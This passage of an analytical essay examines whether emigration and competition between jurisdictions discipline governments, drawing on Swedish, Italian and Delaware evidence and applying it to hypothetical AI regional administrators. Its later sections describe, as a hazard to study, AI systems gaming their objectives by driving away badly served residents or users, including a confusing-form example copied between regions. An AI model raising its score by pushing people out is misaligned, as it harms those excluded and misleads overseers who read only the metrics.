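
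Persuasion can also affect whether people leave. In the fourth experiment, an AI system and professional fundraisers each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7. A government that can persuade people to take small actions might also persuade a few not to move, though donating pennies is a much smaller decision than choosing where to live.

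An administrator can't close a resident's departure by sending a reply, as it can with a complaint. It holds the only official record of her complaint, but if she moves, her new region also records her arrival, and the administrator at home can't edit that record. It can still attribute her departure to the weather or the job market, and she has left nothing in writing to contradict it. Departures are therefore hard to hide, but the reasons for them are easy to misread. How a learning system would interpret them is a separate problem.

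### What emigration did to politics in Sweden

Around 1.3 million Swedes, about a quarter of the country's average population over the period, emigrated between 1860 and 1920, mainly to the United States. Nearly one percent of the population left in 1869 alone. In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) found that this emigration increased political activity in Sweden. Hirschman's 1970 book suggests it would have had the opposite effect, since discontented people could leave.

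Comparing places that lost many people with places that lost few can mislead, because a harsh landlord might have caused both high emigration and weak unions in a district. Karadja and Prawitz avoided this problem by using the weather. Severe frosts between 1864 and 1867 ruined harvests and started the first wave of emigration, but leaving was cheaper for people who lived near one of the two main emigration ports. Frost near a port therefore pushed out more people than the same frost far inland. The first emigrants then sent tickets home to relatives, and up to half of later emigrants travelled on prepaid tickets, so the frosts could affect a district's emigration for decades.

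They then checked whether districts that lost more people for this reason had different politics later, after allowing for the separate effects of frost and of living near a port. In the working-paper version, Karadja and Prawitz (2018) estimate that doubling a district's emigration added 2.3 percentage points to membership of the labour movement (trade unions and the Social Democratic Party), enough to move an average district into the top tenth. Ten percent more emigration raised the left's share of the vote by 1.2 points and turnout by 0.8 points. Districts that had lost more people also joined the 1909 general strike in greater numbers. Frosts outside the growing season had no such effects.

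Local governments in districts with more emigration also spent more per person on welfare, even before 1919, while the rules for local elections still gave the wealthiest residents up to 40 votes each. A change in what ordinary people wanted is hard to credit as the explanation, because they had so little say. Karadja and Prawitz think local elites were probably making concessions, though they can't rule out other explanations.

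They suggest that emigration worked partly by making it safer to protest. Employers punished people for joining a union, and a worker with a brother in Minnesota who could send him a ticket had less to lose. They found no signs that emigrants had instead sent home American ideas. Free churches and temperance lodges, which had strong American links, didn't gain members where emigration was higher.

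Swedish elites reacted to emigration more like Ireland's than East Germany's. Karadja and Prawitz (2016), in an earlier draft, describe landowners who worried about losing farmhands and others who worried about losing conscripts. Politicians repeatedly proposed restrictions on leaving but never enacted them. A public commission charged with ending mass emigration published a 21-volume report in 1913 that recommended reforms to make ordinary people want to stay.

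Pettersson-Lidbom (2020), in a comment also titled *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, disputes the Swedish result, arguing that about 30 percent of Swedish emigrants are missing from the data in a way that biases the estimates. The study compares proportional differences between districts, so the gaps would hardly matter unless some kinds of district missed a larger share of emigrants than others. Karadja and Prawitz (2020), in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom's "Exit, Voice and Political Change"*, say that his own test contradicts his reasoning about this error.

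Pettersson-Lidbom didn't accept that. In the version published in a journal in 2022, he argues that the results don't hold with better control variables, more suitable statistical tests or a better measure of emigration. The Swedish research is the most careful evidence available that emigration can strengthen voice at home, but the unresolved dispute about its data and methods is a good reason not to rely on the exact figures.

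### Italy and the rest of Europe

Emigration from Italy after the 2008 financial crisis seems to have had the effect that Hirschman first expected. Anelli and Peri (2017), in *Does emigration delay political change?*, compared Italian municipalities. To separate the effect of emigration from that of the local troubles that made people leave, they combined economic conditions abroad with each municipality's existing links to particular countries. For example, a town with many earlier emigrants in Germany would lose more people when the German economy did well, regardless of conditions in the town.

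In municipalities that lost more people, the share of local politicians who were young, university-educated or female grew more slowly. Fewer people took part in politics, and parties opposed to the status quo won a smaller share of the vote. These municipalities were also more likely to have their council dismissed. The dismissals are the most worrying finding for the residents who stayed, because they suggest that local government was working worse as well as changing more slowly.

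The same thing could happen across a whole country. Any Hungarian who dislikes the government can move to Vienna or Berlin without a visa, and the government in Budapest might be happy to see its critics leave. Free movement protects individuals from a government they object to, but it could also make that government more secure. East Germany in 1989 suggests that departures can instead encourage protest, though a single country in such an eventful year can't show how much of the protest they caused.

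The American South offers evidence from movement within one country. Karadja and Prawitz cite the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who wrote in 1944 that if large numbers of Black residents left, it would be one of the surest ways to make white Southerners give more consideration to those who remained. They also cite Robert Margo, who concluded in a 1991 study of school spending that the threat of leaving had limited how far local governments could discriminate. Black Southerners mostly had no effective vote, so this is close to the case Warren has in mind.

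More recent work, including Dancygier and colleagues (2025), has looked at resentment among those who stay. *Emigration as an electoral issue* questions studies that infer voters' reactions from local emigration rates. Places that lose many people have other things in common, and researchers can't always control for all of them. Such studies also assume that residents see their situation as the researchers do and change their votes because of it. This objection is hard to answer because few large surveys compare what people in different countries think about emigration.

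### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that different kinds of people left. Sweden's first large wave of emigration came between 1867 and 1879. Most of those emigrants were escaping bad harvests, and they couldn't have been members of the Social Democratic Party, which was founded in 1889. Italy's emigrants left a political system that was already in place, and some of them might have stood for the council. Platini's *Why Emigration During the Great Recession Sustained Fertility Rates in Italy* reports research by Balbo and Anelli which found that the young people who left were more focused on their careers than those who stayed. That fits a loss of potential councillors, although ambition at work isn't the same as an interest in politics.

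Sweden also lost a larger share of its people than Italy did, mainly because its emigration lasted two generations. Sweden lost a quarter of its population over sixty years, while Italy lost about 410,000 of its roughly 60 million people, or 0.7 percent, between 2008 and 2014. Sweden's net loss from 1870 to 1910 was about 4.2 people per thousand each year, roughly four times Italy's rate of about 1 per thousand.

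Timing may therefore explain the difference better than scale. In Sweden, emigration had no clear effect on the labour movement in 1890 or 1895. An effect appears only from 1900, more than thirty years after the frosts, whereas Anelli and Peri looked at Italian politics within a few years of the departures. Both studies could be right if a place loses its most active people first and gains from its links abroad much later. Nobody has tested this directly, and the later gains would do little for people living through the early losses.

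Ties to emigrants matter in the Swedish account because they gave people at home a credible exit. They can't be the whole explanation, since Italian towns also had links abroad, which Anelli and Peri used to predict who would leave. Money sent home could increase or reduce pressure on the government. A family with a daughter earning abroad depends less on a local party's favours and can risk annoying it. But if the daughter pays for her parents' doctor, the government is under less pressure to provide one. Researchers have found both good and bad effects of remittances on political institutions.

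The bargaining power Swedish workers gained from a credible option to emigrate also depended on others needing their labour. Unions could strike, and employers had trouble replacing the strikers. Of 748 strikes between 1863 and 1902, 47 percent ended in concessions to the workers and 20 percent in the employers' favour, though the unions did not win the 1909 strike. The landowners who complained about emigration were short of farmhands. If machines had been harvesting the crops, workers could still have left for America, and that option would still have made them braver about joining a union, but landowners and the government would have had little reason to mind.

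## Does competition between jurisdictions produce better government goals?

Swedish landowners worried mainly about losing people to one country, and only while the emigration lasted. Some economists think governments should always have to compete for mobile residents and firms, because the competition disciplines them. This view is known as competitive federalism. If they are right, an AI administrator with a bad goal would lose people to a neighbour with a better one until it changed its goal.

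### Tiebout's towns

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Tiebout's *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956), which starts from a problem with shared services such as parks and policing. If a government asks residents what a new park is worth to them and plans to tax them accordingly, they will give low answers, because each hopes the others will pay. Tiebout thought that people reveal which local services they really want by choosing where to live.

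Suppose 200 households live in one town, and good schools would add £1,500 a year to each household's taxes. The 80 households with children value good schools at £3,000 a year, and the other 120 value them at £500. The town votes against the schools, 120 to 80. Now suppose a second town has good schools and the higher taxes. The 80 households with children move there, and each is £1,500 a year better off. The other 120 lose nothing, and nobody gets the schools without paying for them.

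Tiebout's full model rests on seven assumptions:

- People can move freely, and they move to the town that suits them best.
- They know what every town charges and provides.
- There are many towns to choose from.
- Nobody has to live near a job. Tiebout suggests imagining that everyone lives on dividends.
- What one town provides doesn't help or harm its neighbours.
- Each town has a best size, because something in it is limited, such as the length of its beach.
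- Towns below their best size try to attract people, and towns above it try to lose them.

Tiebout knew that his assumptions weren't realistic. He treated the cost of moving as the cost of registering a preference, and accepted that the higher it is, the worse the result. He also accepted that towns affect each other. A town gains when a neighbouring town sprays its elms against disease, and suffers when a neighbouring town's police are inadequate. In serious cases, he thought, towns might need to provide services jointly. He could cite only a few studies on how well informed people are when they choose where to live, though Somin has since argued that they are better informed than voters.

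Automation would change how well some of the assumptions fit. If machines did most of the work and people lived on dividends or state payments, many more people could choose a town without thinking about jobs. But a town funded by taxes on machines would also have less reason to attract newcomers.

In Tiebout's model, governments don't change their goals. Each town's mix of taxes and services is fixed, and Tiebout wrote that the economic system "adopted" the successful towns, which made no attempt to adapt to residents. If one region's AI administrator aimed for short hospital waits and another's for long appointments, patients would move to the region they preferred and both goals would survive. Residents would gain because more of them would live under a goal they liked. But if every region aimed for short waits, patients who wanted long appointments would need someone to found a new region,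 as supporters of charter cities hope to do.

Tiebout thought competition put pressure on costs. A city manager whose taxes are high compared with those of similar towns, he wrote, "will find himself out of a job". This pressure applies to the means a government uses rather than its goals, and it seems to rely on voters or a council to dismiss the manager.

### Governments that want revenue

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave competition a bigger role in *The Power to Tax* (1980). They assumed that a government wants as much revenue as it can get and that elections do little to stop it. Mobility then limits what it can take. If a neighbouring region provides the same services for £5,000 a year, and moving would cost a household the equivalent of £800 a year, a region can charge that household at most £5,800. A national government faces a much looser limit, because emigrating costs far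 more than moving to the next region. Brennan and Buchanan therefore wanted regions to do more of the taxing, and predicted that government as a whole would be smaller where they did. They also expected governments to try to escape the limit by agreeing not to compete. AI administrators might avoid competing even without an explicit agreement.

An AI administrator might not want revenue for its own sake, but almost any goal costs money. The £5,800 ceiling therefore limits how far the administrator can pursue its goal, whatever that is, but doesn't change the goal itself.

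In 1995, the political scientist Barry Weingast set out five conditions under which a federal system protects markets from its own governments. National and regional governments must each have a defined area of authority. Regions must have the main responsibility for their own economies, and the national government must keep trade flowing freely between them. Regions must also bear the consequences of their budgets, without bailouts or unlimited borrowing. The national government must not be able to take back the regions' powers whenever it likes.

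The Nigerian treasury broke the budget condition when it covered the railway's losses. A national ministry that could update every region's AI administrator overnight would break the last condition, even if the constitution guaranteed the regions' independence. Weingast's conditions are also about markets, so a federation could meet all of them and still treat its sick residents badly if investors did not care about those residents.

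### The race to the bottom

Other economists think competition for mobile capital leaves governments unable to pay for services their residents want. George Zodrow and Peter Mieszkowski set out the standard model in 1986. A simpler example with invented numbers shows how it works.

Two regions each have 50 factories and tax each factory £2 million a year, so each region has £100 million for clinics. When one region undercuts the other, four factories move to it for every £100,000 of difference in the tax. If the north cuts its tax to £1.5 million, 20 factories arrive and it collects £105 million, while the south is left with £60 million. The south matches the cut, the factories go back, and each region now has £75 million. Either can still gain a little by cutting again. The cuts stop at £1.25 million, because a further cut would lose more revenue than it brought in.

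The factories are then back where they started, and each region has £62.5 million for clinics. Neither region can undo this alone. If the north went back to £2 million, it would lose 30 factories and collect only £40 million.

Brennan and Buchanan could accept every number in this example. Losing the £37.5 million helped residents if the money would have paid for ministers' cars and harmed them if it would have paid for nurses. The two theories disagree mainly about how governments spend their last few million pounds. Competition of this kind cuts the budget of a government with good goals as readily as that of a government with bad ones, so it is a poor test of the goals.

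Economists' tests of Brennan and Buchanan's prediction of smaller government have had mixed results. Wallace Oates, in *Searching for Leviathan* (1985), found no clear link between decentralisation and the size of government. Jonathan Rodden's *Reviving Leviathan* (2003) suggests a reason. Decentralisation was associated with smaller government where local authorities raised their own taxes, and with larger government where they depended on central funding. This is a reason for caution about paying each region a fixed sum per resident, although such a payment, unlike most grants, would stop when the resident left.

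Governments seem to compete over company taxes, where the evidence is clearer. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano found in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (2008) that rich countries responded to one another's rates in the 1980s and 1990s. Headline rates have fallen a long way since then, but corporate taxes still bring in substantial revenue, partly because many governments taxed a wider range of profits when they cut the rate.

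### Do people move for better local conditions?

Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, tested the first step of Tiebout's argument with air pollution. They divided urban California into 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and compared population changes between 1990 and 2000 in circles close to factories that had to report toxic chemical emissions with changes in the other circles.

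Circles already exposed to pollution in 1990 lost 10 to 16 percent of their population relative to unexposed ones. Those that became exposed during the decade lost 5 to 9 percent, and those where exposure ended gained 5 to 7 percent. These averages count a nearly empty circle as much as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the loss in places exposed from the start shrank to 1 to 5 percent, and the effect of new pollution was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. So people respond to local conditions, but far fewer of them than the unweighted figures suggest.

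The moves also changed who lived where. Average household income grew by roughly $2,000 to $3,000 less in neighbourhoods exposed from the start, although this result was weaker after weighting. De Silva, Schiller and colleagues found a similar pattern between American counties in *Tiebout Sorting and Toxic Releases*. The households that moved to cleaner places were relatively rich, and they suggest that migration could help sustain differences in exposure. The people left near the factory are then those with the least money to move and probably the least influence.

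Many of the Californians who moved may have stayed under the same government. Banzhaf and Walsh expected most people to move within a metropolitan area, and they compared some neighbourhoods within the same school district. They did not test whether any council responded by restraining a factory. The study is good evidence that people sort themselves by local quality, but not that this sorting improves anyone's government.

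### Delaware rewrites its company law

Delaware recently changed its corporate law very quickly because companies threatened to leave. American companies can choose which state's law governs relations between their directors and shareholders, wherever their offices are, and they can switch states without moving any employees. Delaware has long been the favourite, and Hals, in *Delaware lawmakers approve corporate bill that critics call giveaway to billionaires* (2025), reported that corporate business supplies more than 20 percent of the state's budget revenue. One legislator put the sum at $2.2 billion, for a population of about a million.

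In 2024 a judge in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business disputes, cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. Musk moved Tesla's legal home to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware. Early in 2025, news broke that Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls, might follow. The next day, Quartz reported, Governor Matt Meyer met lawyers who had represented Musk, Meta and Tesla. Records obtained by CNBC and quoted by Common Dreams show that he also invited Meta's corporate secretary to a meeting. Legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 in mid-February and passed it on 25 March.

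The law makes it harder to sue over deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as a sale of company assets to that shareholder. In most cases the other shareholders can no longer challenge the deal if a board committee with a majority of independent directors approved it, or if the public shareholders voted for it. The law also limits the records shareholders can demand when they suspect a conflict of interest.

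Controlling shareholders and directors wanted these changes. Spotlight Delaware reported that the drafters included a lawyer from a firm that had defended Musk and two former senior judges whose current firms regularly defend corporations against small shareholders. Pension fund managers and shareholders' lawyers opposed the bill. Delaware's residents had an interest in the bill too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Meyer told them the state needed the law to continue without a sales tax. Most of the shareholders who lost protection presumably live in other states and can't vote in Delaware. In Tiebout's terms, their loss is a spillover, and competition gave Delaware no reason to take it into account.

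Opponents warned that investors could also use exit, by pressing companies to move to states that protected investors better. That is difficult, because directors normally propose a move and a controlling shareholder may be able to carry the vote. According to A&O Shearman's *Beyond DExit* (2026), Michael Dell and the investment firm Silver Lake together had enough votes to guarantee Dell's move from Delaware to Texas in June 2026. Ordinary shareholders can sometimes block a move. Texas Capital Bancshares' proposal to move to Texas failed in April 2026 after two firms that advise investors recommended voting against it.

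Defenders of this competition can reply that investors pay less for shares in a company with weak protections, so founders have a reason to choose good law. This argument is reasonable for a company about to sell shares for the first time, but weaker for an established one whose founder sold shares years ago under stricter rules and can now change those rules.

### What the courts did, and whether firms stayed

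Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged a $117 million asset deal between the company and its majority owner. A committee of directors had approved the deal in 2024, but the shareholders never voted on it. Under the earlier case law, a controlling owner generally needed both approvals to avoid court review of whether the deal was fair. Rutledge sued in May 2025 and argued that the new law was unconstitutional.

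The law applied to older deals that nobody had sued over before 17 February 2025, including Rutledge's. In a statement carried by WGMD's *Governor Meyer Signs Senate Bill 21 Strengthening Delaware's Corporate Law*, the governor's office had called the law "not retroactive" because it spared lawsuits filed before that date.

On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously. According to a summary by Reed Smith, a law firm, the court held that the law neither took away powers that the state constitution gives the Court of Chancery nor unlawfully removed claims that shareholders already had. It didn't decide whether the Clearway deal was fair. Faruqi & Faruqi's *DExit Averted?* (2026), written by lawyers who represent investors, advises shareholders to rely less on the threat of a lawsuit and more on bargaining before a deal and contesting board elections. The threat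 that some companies would leave Delaware thus weakened one form of shareholder voice, the lawsuit, in all companies incorporated there.

Companies have kept leaving Delaware. Its share of companies going public fell to 61.8 percent in 2025, from a historical average near 87 percent, according to a paper by Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026). The share fell less among large companies, from over 80 percent to 77 percent in 2025, according to Akin's *Is It Time To DExit?* Akin also reports that Texas attracted more proposed moves in 2026 by mid-April than in all of 2025. More companies might have left without the new law, but nobody can say how many.

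A company pays Delaware's franchise tax every year it keeps its legal home there. Edwards and Chatman argue that for a sizeable group of public companies, this tax alone may justify the cost of moving. If so, Delaware weakened shareholders' rights without addressing one of the reasons companies have to leave. The companies that spoke to the governor were a small and unusual sample of those with a reason to leave.

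Texas has gone further than Delaware. It lets companies require shareholders to hold a minimum stake, up to 3 percent of the stock, before suing on the company's behalf, and a federal court used that rule to dismiss a case against Southwest Airlines brought by a man with 100 shares. Texas also allows companies to send shareholder disputes to private arbitration. Delaware has prohibited this, which is evidence against a simple race to the bottom. Elections may also slow the race. Texans elected a Democratic governor, Gina Hinojosa, in November 2026, and Newsday's *Texas going blue portends big changes in corporate power* (2026), an opinion column, predicts that company insiders will lose influence there.

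### What an AI administrator would compete on

An administrator that responded only to the threat of departure would give more weight to the preferences of people who were readier to leave. Suppose 60,000 residents want longer appointments and 500 of them would move over it, while 10,000 want shorter waits and 1,500 of them would move. Longer appointments would win a vote by six to one, but the administrator would choose shorter waits because it would lose 500 residents instead of 1,500. This would be fair only if the people ready to move happened to want what the others wanted, and the Delaware case shows that they may want the opposite.

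Competition also works only on what people can compare. Tiebout noted that the costs of rival towns "are a matter of public record". Tax rates and average hospital waits are easy to look up, but a rule that keeps patients off the waiting list may not appear in any table. An administrator competing for residents would therefore have an extra reason to tighten that rule. Pollution was once just as hard to check. The Californians near the factories could not look up local emissions until the figures became public in 1989.

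*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, which draws on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that a minority of well-informed movers can put enough pressure on local governments to benefit everyone. A town usually sets one tax rate, so newcomers who compare towns and help keep the rate low also help residents who never made the comparison.

That benefit depends on the town offering everyone the same terms. Delaware's governor met the lawyers of a few powerful companies, but the law that followed applied to every company in the state. An AI administrator with detailed records could make each resident a different offer. If a surgeon was thinking of leaving, it could give her a lower tax bill and her son a quick appointment, and keep the old rules for everyone else. The informed movers would get what they wanted without improving anything for their neighbours. A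 law requiring the same terms for residents in the same position would prevent this, though somebody would have to check the administrator's offers.

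## What does an AI administrator learn when people leave?

Competition for residents can improve an administrator's goals only if the administrator treats a departure as a sign that something is wrong. Whether it does depends on how it measures its performance and what data it still has after people leave. An administrator that keeps retraining on data from its current residents may instead learn that things are improving, because the people it served worst no longer appear in that data.

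### A rising average

Suppose a region has 100 residents, and its administrator's goal is to raise their average life satisfaction, which a yearly survey measures from 0 to 10. Eighty residents rate their lives 8 and twenty rate them 3, so the average is 7.0. The twenty have chronic illnesses and need longer appointments than the health service gives them. If they leave, the average rises to 8.0, although nobody who stayed is better off.

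The administrator could lengthen appointments instead. Suppose each of the eighty then loses half a point because they wait longer, and each of the twenty gains 3 points. The average rises only to 7.2. The reform does more good than harm, but an administrator that maximises the average would get a higher one by letting the twenty leave. It would even have a reason to treat them slightly worse if that made them leave sooner.

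Under this goal, the average rises when someone who rates her life below it leaves, and falls when someone above it leaves. In Clark and colleagues' game, this means the value to the administrator of a resident's staying (L) is negative for the people with the most reason to go. The administrator would take a threat to leave seriously from one of the contented eighty, but they have little reason to make one.

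The result changes with the way the administrator keeps score:

| Score | Nothing changes | The twenty leave | Longer appointments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of current residents | 7.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
| Total of current residents | 700 | 640 | 720 |
| Lowest rating among current residents | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Average of the original hundred, if the leavers rate their new lives 3.5 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 7.2 |
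| Average of the original hundred, if the leavers rate their new lives 5 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

An administrator that maximises the total would choose the reform. But like a region that is paid for each resident, it would have a reason to make leaving difficult, even for someone who would be happier elsewhere. It could also raise the total by crowding people in. If 100 newcomers arrived who rated their lives 3, and their arrival lowered each existing resident's rating by 2 points, the total would rise from 700 to 800 while the average fell to 4.0.

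If people who left are still counted, the administrator no longer gains by making unhappy people disappear, but it still gets credit for the hospitals in the next region. If the twenty would rate their new lives 5, their departure scores higher than the reform, even though the reform would have brought each of them to 6. Designers could avoid this by fixing each leaver's rating at her last survey response. The departures would then leave the score at 7.0, and the only way to raise it would be to improve people's lives before they left. That rule can be unfair in its own way, since a woman who had a bad year and then moved for a better job would count against the region indefinitely.

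### Minorities that drop out of the data

An administrator can lose a minority in this way even if no one chose a bad score. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) examines systems trained in the usual way, to minimize average loss, where loss measures how badly the system serves a person. A small group adds little to the average, so a system can have a low average loss and still serve that group badly. Hashimoto and colleagues call this representation disparity. Their example is speech recognition, which works well for most people and much less well for speakers with minority accents.

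The problem can get worse over time, because people who get poor service from a system tend to stop using it. The next version then trains on data that includes fewer of them, serves them worse, and loses more of them.

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size that want opposite things, represented as −1 and 1. The loss is the squared distance between what a person wants and what the system does. The average loss is lowest at 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. In each round, some users leave, and more leave where the loss is higher. A fixed number of new users join each group, and the system retrains on its current users.

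The even split is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the system moves towards what that group wants, its members leave less often, and the gap widens. Under the example's leaving rule, about 37 percent of a group with a loss of 1 stays each round, and a small gap grows by roughly 10 percent a round. The system ends up giving the larger group exactly what it wants. The other group's loss is then 4, and only about 2 percent of its members stay each round.

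Governments lose people far more slowly than apps do. If about 1 percent of residents left each year at a loss of 1, the same calculation gives a gap that grows by about 1 percent a year and doubles in about 70 years. So the effect is probably slight where people can leave only by emigrating. The gap could grow much faster within a country if residents can easily switch between automated clinics or opt out of an automated service, and the service then retrains on those who remain.

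As a remedy, Hashimoto and colleagues propose training for the worst case. The designers choose how small a group they want to protect, and the system minimises the loss for the least favourable mix of users that could contain a group of that size. Training ignores everyone whose loss is below a threshold and gives people more weight the further their loss is above it. The designers don't need to know which groups exist or who belongs to them. In a simulation, ordinary training served two groups equally well at first, but in most runs accuracy for the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Worst-case training kept that group's accuracy at about 80 percent.

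They also tested the idea on people, with a tool that suggests the next word as someone types a tweet. They trained versions on different mixtures of tweets in African-American and Standard American English, and collected ratings from 1,000 participants. They estimated that worst-case training raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to keep using the tool from 70 to 85 percent. The majority's satisfaction fell slightly. The researchers recorded people's answers only once and simulated how the user population would change.

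Applying this method directly to government would be risky. Hashimoto and colleagues say it is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, criminal justice and admissions, partly because the people it protects may not be the groups that have suffered discrimination. It also can't distinguish a badly served minority from people pretending to be badly served, and residents who want a bigger allowance have a reason to pretend. The method improves things for the people who are present, but an administrator that could influence who is present might instead meet a worst-case goal by getting the worst-off residents to leave. In the region of 100, the lowest rating rises from 3 to 8 when the twenty leave.

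### Systems that gain by changing their population

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will raise its score by changing its users. A news site's recommendation system that is scored on how well it predicts readers' clicks can do better by improving its predictions or by making its readers easier to predict. If some kinds of reader are more predictable than others, the system has an incentive to drive the less predictable ones away, because its designers scored it on accurate prediction without ruling out this way of achieving it.

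A system may have such an incentive and never act on it. If training rewards a system only for its immediate results, it doesn't reward the system for a departure that will improve its score next month. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the system behaves as if it weren't there, and they asked what would lead a system to act on it.

One of their tests was a game in which an agent could take a small gain now at the cost of a worse position in the next round. They trained it to care only about the present round, so it should always have taken the gain. Agents trained by an ordinary method did. The researchers then added a second layer of training, which ran many agents side by side and periodically replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large enough groups, many agents started giving up present gains for future ones, although what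 they were rewarded for had not changed. Another common learning method failed the test in three of five runs even without the second layer.

In a simulated news site, readers came back more often if they liked the top story, and they became more interested in whatever the site showed them. Adding a second layer of training made the system better at predicting clicks, but it also made the readership and its interests change faster. Among systems that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, those with the second layer changed their readership more than equally accurate systems without it. The simulation was simple, and the researchers built in the possibility of driving readers away, so the result shows only that a change in training can make a system exploit that possibility more.

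A government could add a second layer of this kind without thinking of it as training. Suppose a ministry runs twenty regional administrators and each year replaces the four that have the lowest average satisfaction with copies of the four that have the highest. One administrator happens to use a confusing form for long-term patients. Some of these patients give up and move away, which raises the region's average, so the ministry copies that administrator, including its form, into other regions. After a few years every region might use the form, although no administrator planned to drive anyone out. Ministers who saw only the satisfaction rankings would think the policy was working.

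Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating systems between copies of the environment, so that a system that changed its users would move on before it could benefit. This worked well in the simple tests but failed in the simulated news site. A ministry could similarly rotate its administrators between regions, but the method assumes that the environments don't affect each other, and regions do when residents move between them.

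### Several administrators that retrain

People who leave one administrator become part of another's data. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) analyses what happens when users gradually move to services that suit them better while each service keeps adjusting to its current users. Tiebout's model, by contrast, holds each town's policies fixed.

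They prove that the total loss across all users never rises during this process. They also show which outcomes are stable, meaning that the system returns to them after a small disturbance. Apart from some fragile exceptions, every stable outcome is segmented, with each group entirely in one service. A segmented outcome is stable if every group strictly prefers its own service to each of the others, and unstable if any group would rather switch.

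In an invented example, health policy is measured on a scale from 0, where the service does everything it can to shorten waits, to 10, where it does everything it can to lengthen appointments. Three groups of equal size have ideal policies at 0, 4 and 10, and a resident's loss is again the square of the distance between her ideal and the actual policy. For any set of residents, the average of their ideals is the policy with the lowest average loss, and each administrator moves to that policy for the people it governs.

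| Governments, and the groups in each | Policies | Loss of group 0 | Loss of group 4 | Loss of group 10 | Mean loss | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with everybody | 4.67 | 21.8 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 16.9 | Nowhere else to go |
| Two: 0 and 4 together, 10 alone | 2 and 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.67 | Yes |
| Two: 0 alone, 4 and 10 together | 0 and 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 6.0 | Yes |
| Two: 0 and 10 together, 4 alone | 5 and 4 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 16.7 | No, group 0 would switch |

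When there is only one government, its administrator learns the wrong lesson from departures. Dean and colleagues suggest treating people who opt out as users of a service that never changes. If that outside option has a loss of 25, group 10 leaves, because its loss under the government is 28.4. The administrator then recalculates for the people who remain and moves from 4.67 to 2, further from group 10. A member of group 10 who came back would now have a loss of 64.

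A second government greatly reduces the mean loss, but how much depends on where the two governments start. If their first policies are 1 and 8, group 4 is nearer to the first government and joins it. The policies then settle at 2 and 10, and the mean loss is 2.67. If both start one point lower, at 0 and 7, group 4 is nearer to the second government. Nobody then wants to move, and the mean loss stays at 6.0.

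Group 4 would be better off if everyone in it left that second arrangement together. If the whole group moved in with group 0, the policy there would shift to 2, and group 4's loss would fall from 9 to 4. But the first person to move would have a loss of 16, because the policy there would still be 0. Others would want to follow only after about a fifth of the group had left and both administrators had adjusted. Since nobody gains by moving first, the group would have to organise, which is also what makes voice difficult.

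The second government also makes group 4 worse off in either outcome, raising its loss from 0.4 to 4 or 9. Under one government, group 4 had nearly what it wanted because it stood between the other two groups. Dean and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with 50 groups, where each additional service reduced the total loss but increased the loss of some groups.

Finding the best division is a form of the statistical problem of sorting data points into clusters, which is computationally hard in general. People who each move to the nearest good option can't be relied on to solve it. A stable outcome can be far worse than the best one when the groups differ in size. Suppose two groups of 45 residents have their ideals at 0 and 1, and a group of 10 has its ideal at 6. The best arrangement for two governments gives the ten their own government, with a mean loss of 0.23. But if the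 ten share a government with the group at 1, the policies settle at 0 and about 1.9, and nobody wants to switch. The mean loss is then about nine times higher, and most of it falls on the ten.

Sorting can do harm that the loss doesn't measure. In a simulation with Californian census data, Dean and colleagues initially spread six racial groups almost evenly over three services that predicted commuting times, and the groups ended up segmented by service. They point out that in some settings the harm of segregation may outweigh the gain in accuracy. Segmentation hardly matters for commuting predictions, but with governments it would mean that different racial groups lived in different places.

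The model assumes that users can move freely, that each service knows its users' losses, and that no service tries to attract new users. An administrator that wanted more residents might design its policy for people who live elsewhere. The model also assumes that users never choose by mistake. In *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, Su and Dean (2024) let some users choose at random, with users arriving one at a time, and found that the services still settle, though possibly into a poor arrangement.

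### Administrators that know only their own residents

In the example with three groups, no single policy could have suited everyone, but services can fail people even when such a policy exists. In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) assume that each user has a service she favours out of habit or familiarity. She uses that one some of the time and otherwise picks whichever serves her best. This attachment resembles Hirschman's loyalty because it keeps people where they are regardless of quality.

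They prove that when users follow habit at least half the time, services can fall into what they call the overspecialisation trap. A service can fit its own users perfectly but would serve the whole population arbitrarily badly, even though a model that serves everybody well exists. Each service learns only from its own users and comes to fit them best. Even users who choose on quality then end up with the service they already favoured, so the service never gets data from anyone else.

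Suppose everyone in a region's remote villages has moved away, and the administrator now deals only with people who live near a hospital. It learns that patients need no help with travel, which is true of all its current patients. A rule that paid for travel according to distance would suit both them and villagers, but the administrator has no data from which to learn it. A former villager who considers moving back sees that there is no travel allowance and stays away, so the administrator never gets that data.

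Most people stay in the country where they grew up, so attachment is probably far stronger for governments than for apps. But the theorem shows that the trap exists in some cases and doesn't establish how common they are. An administrator could also look beyond its own residents' records, for example by reading research on rural health or examining how the region treated villagers before they left.

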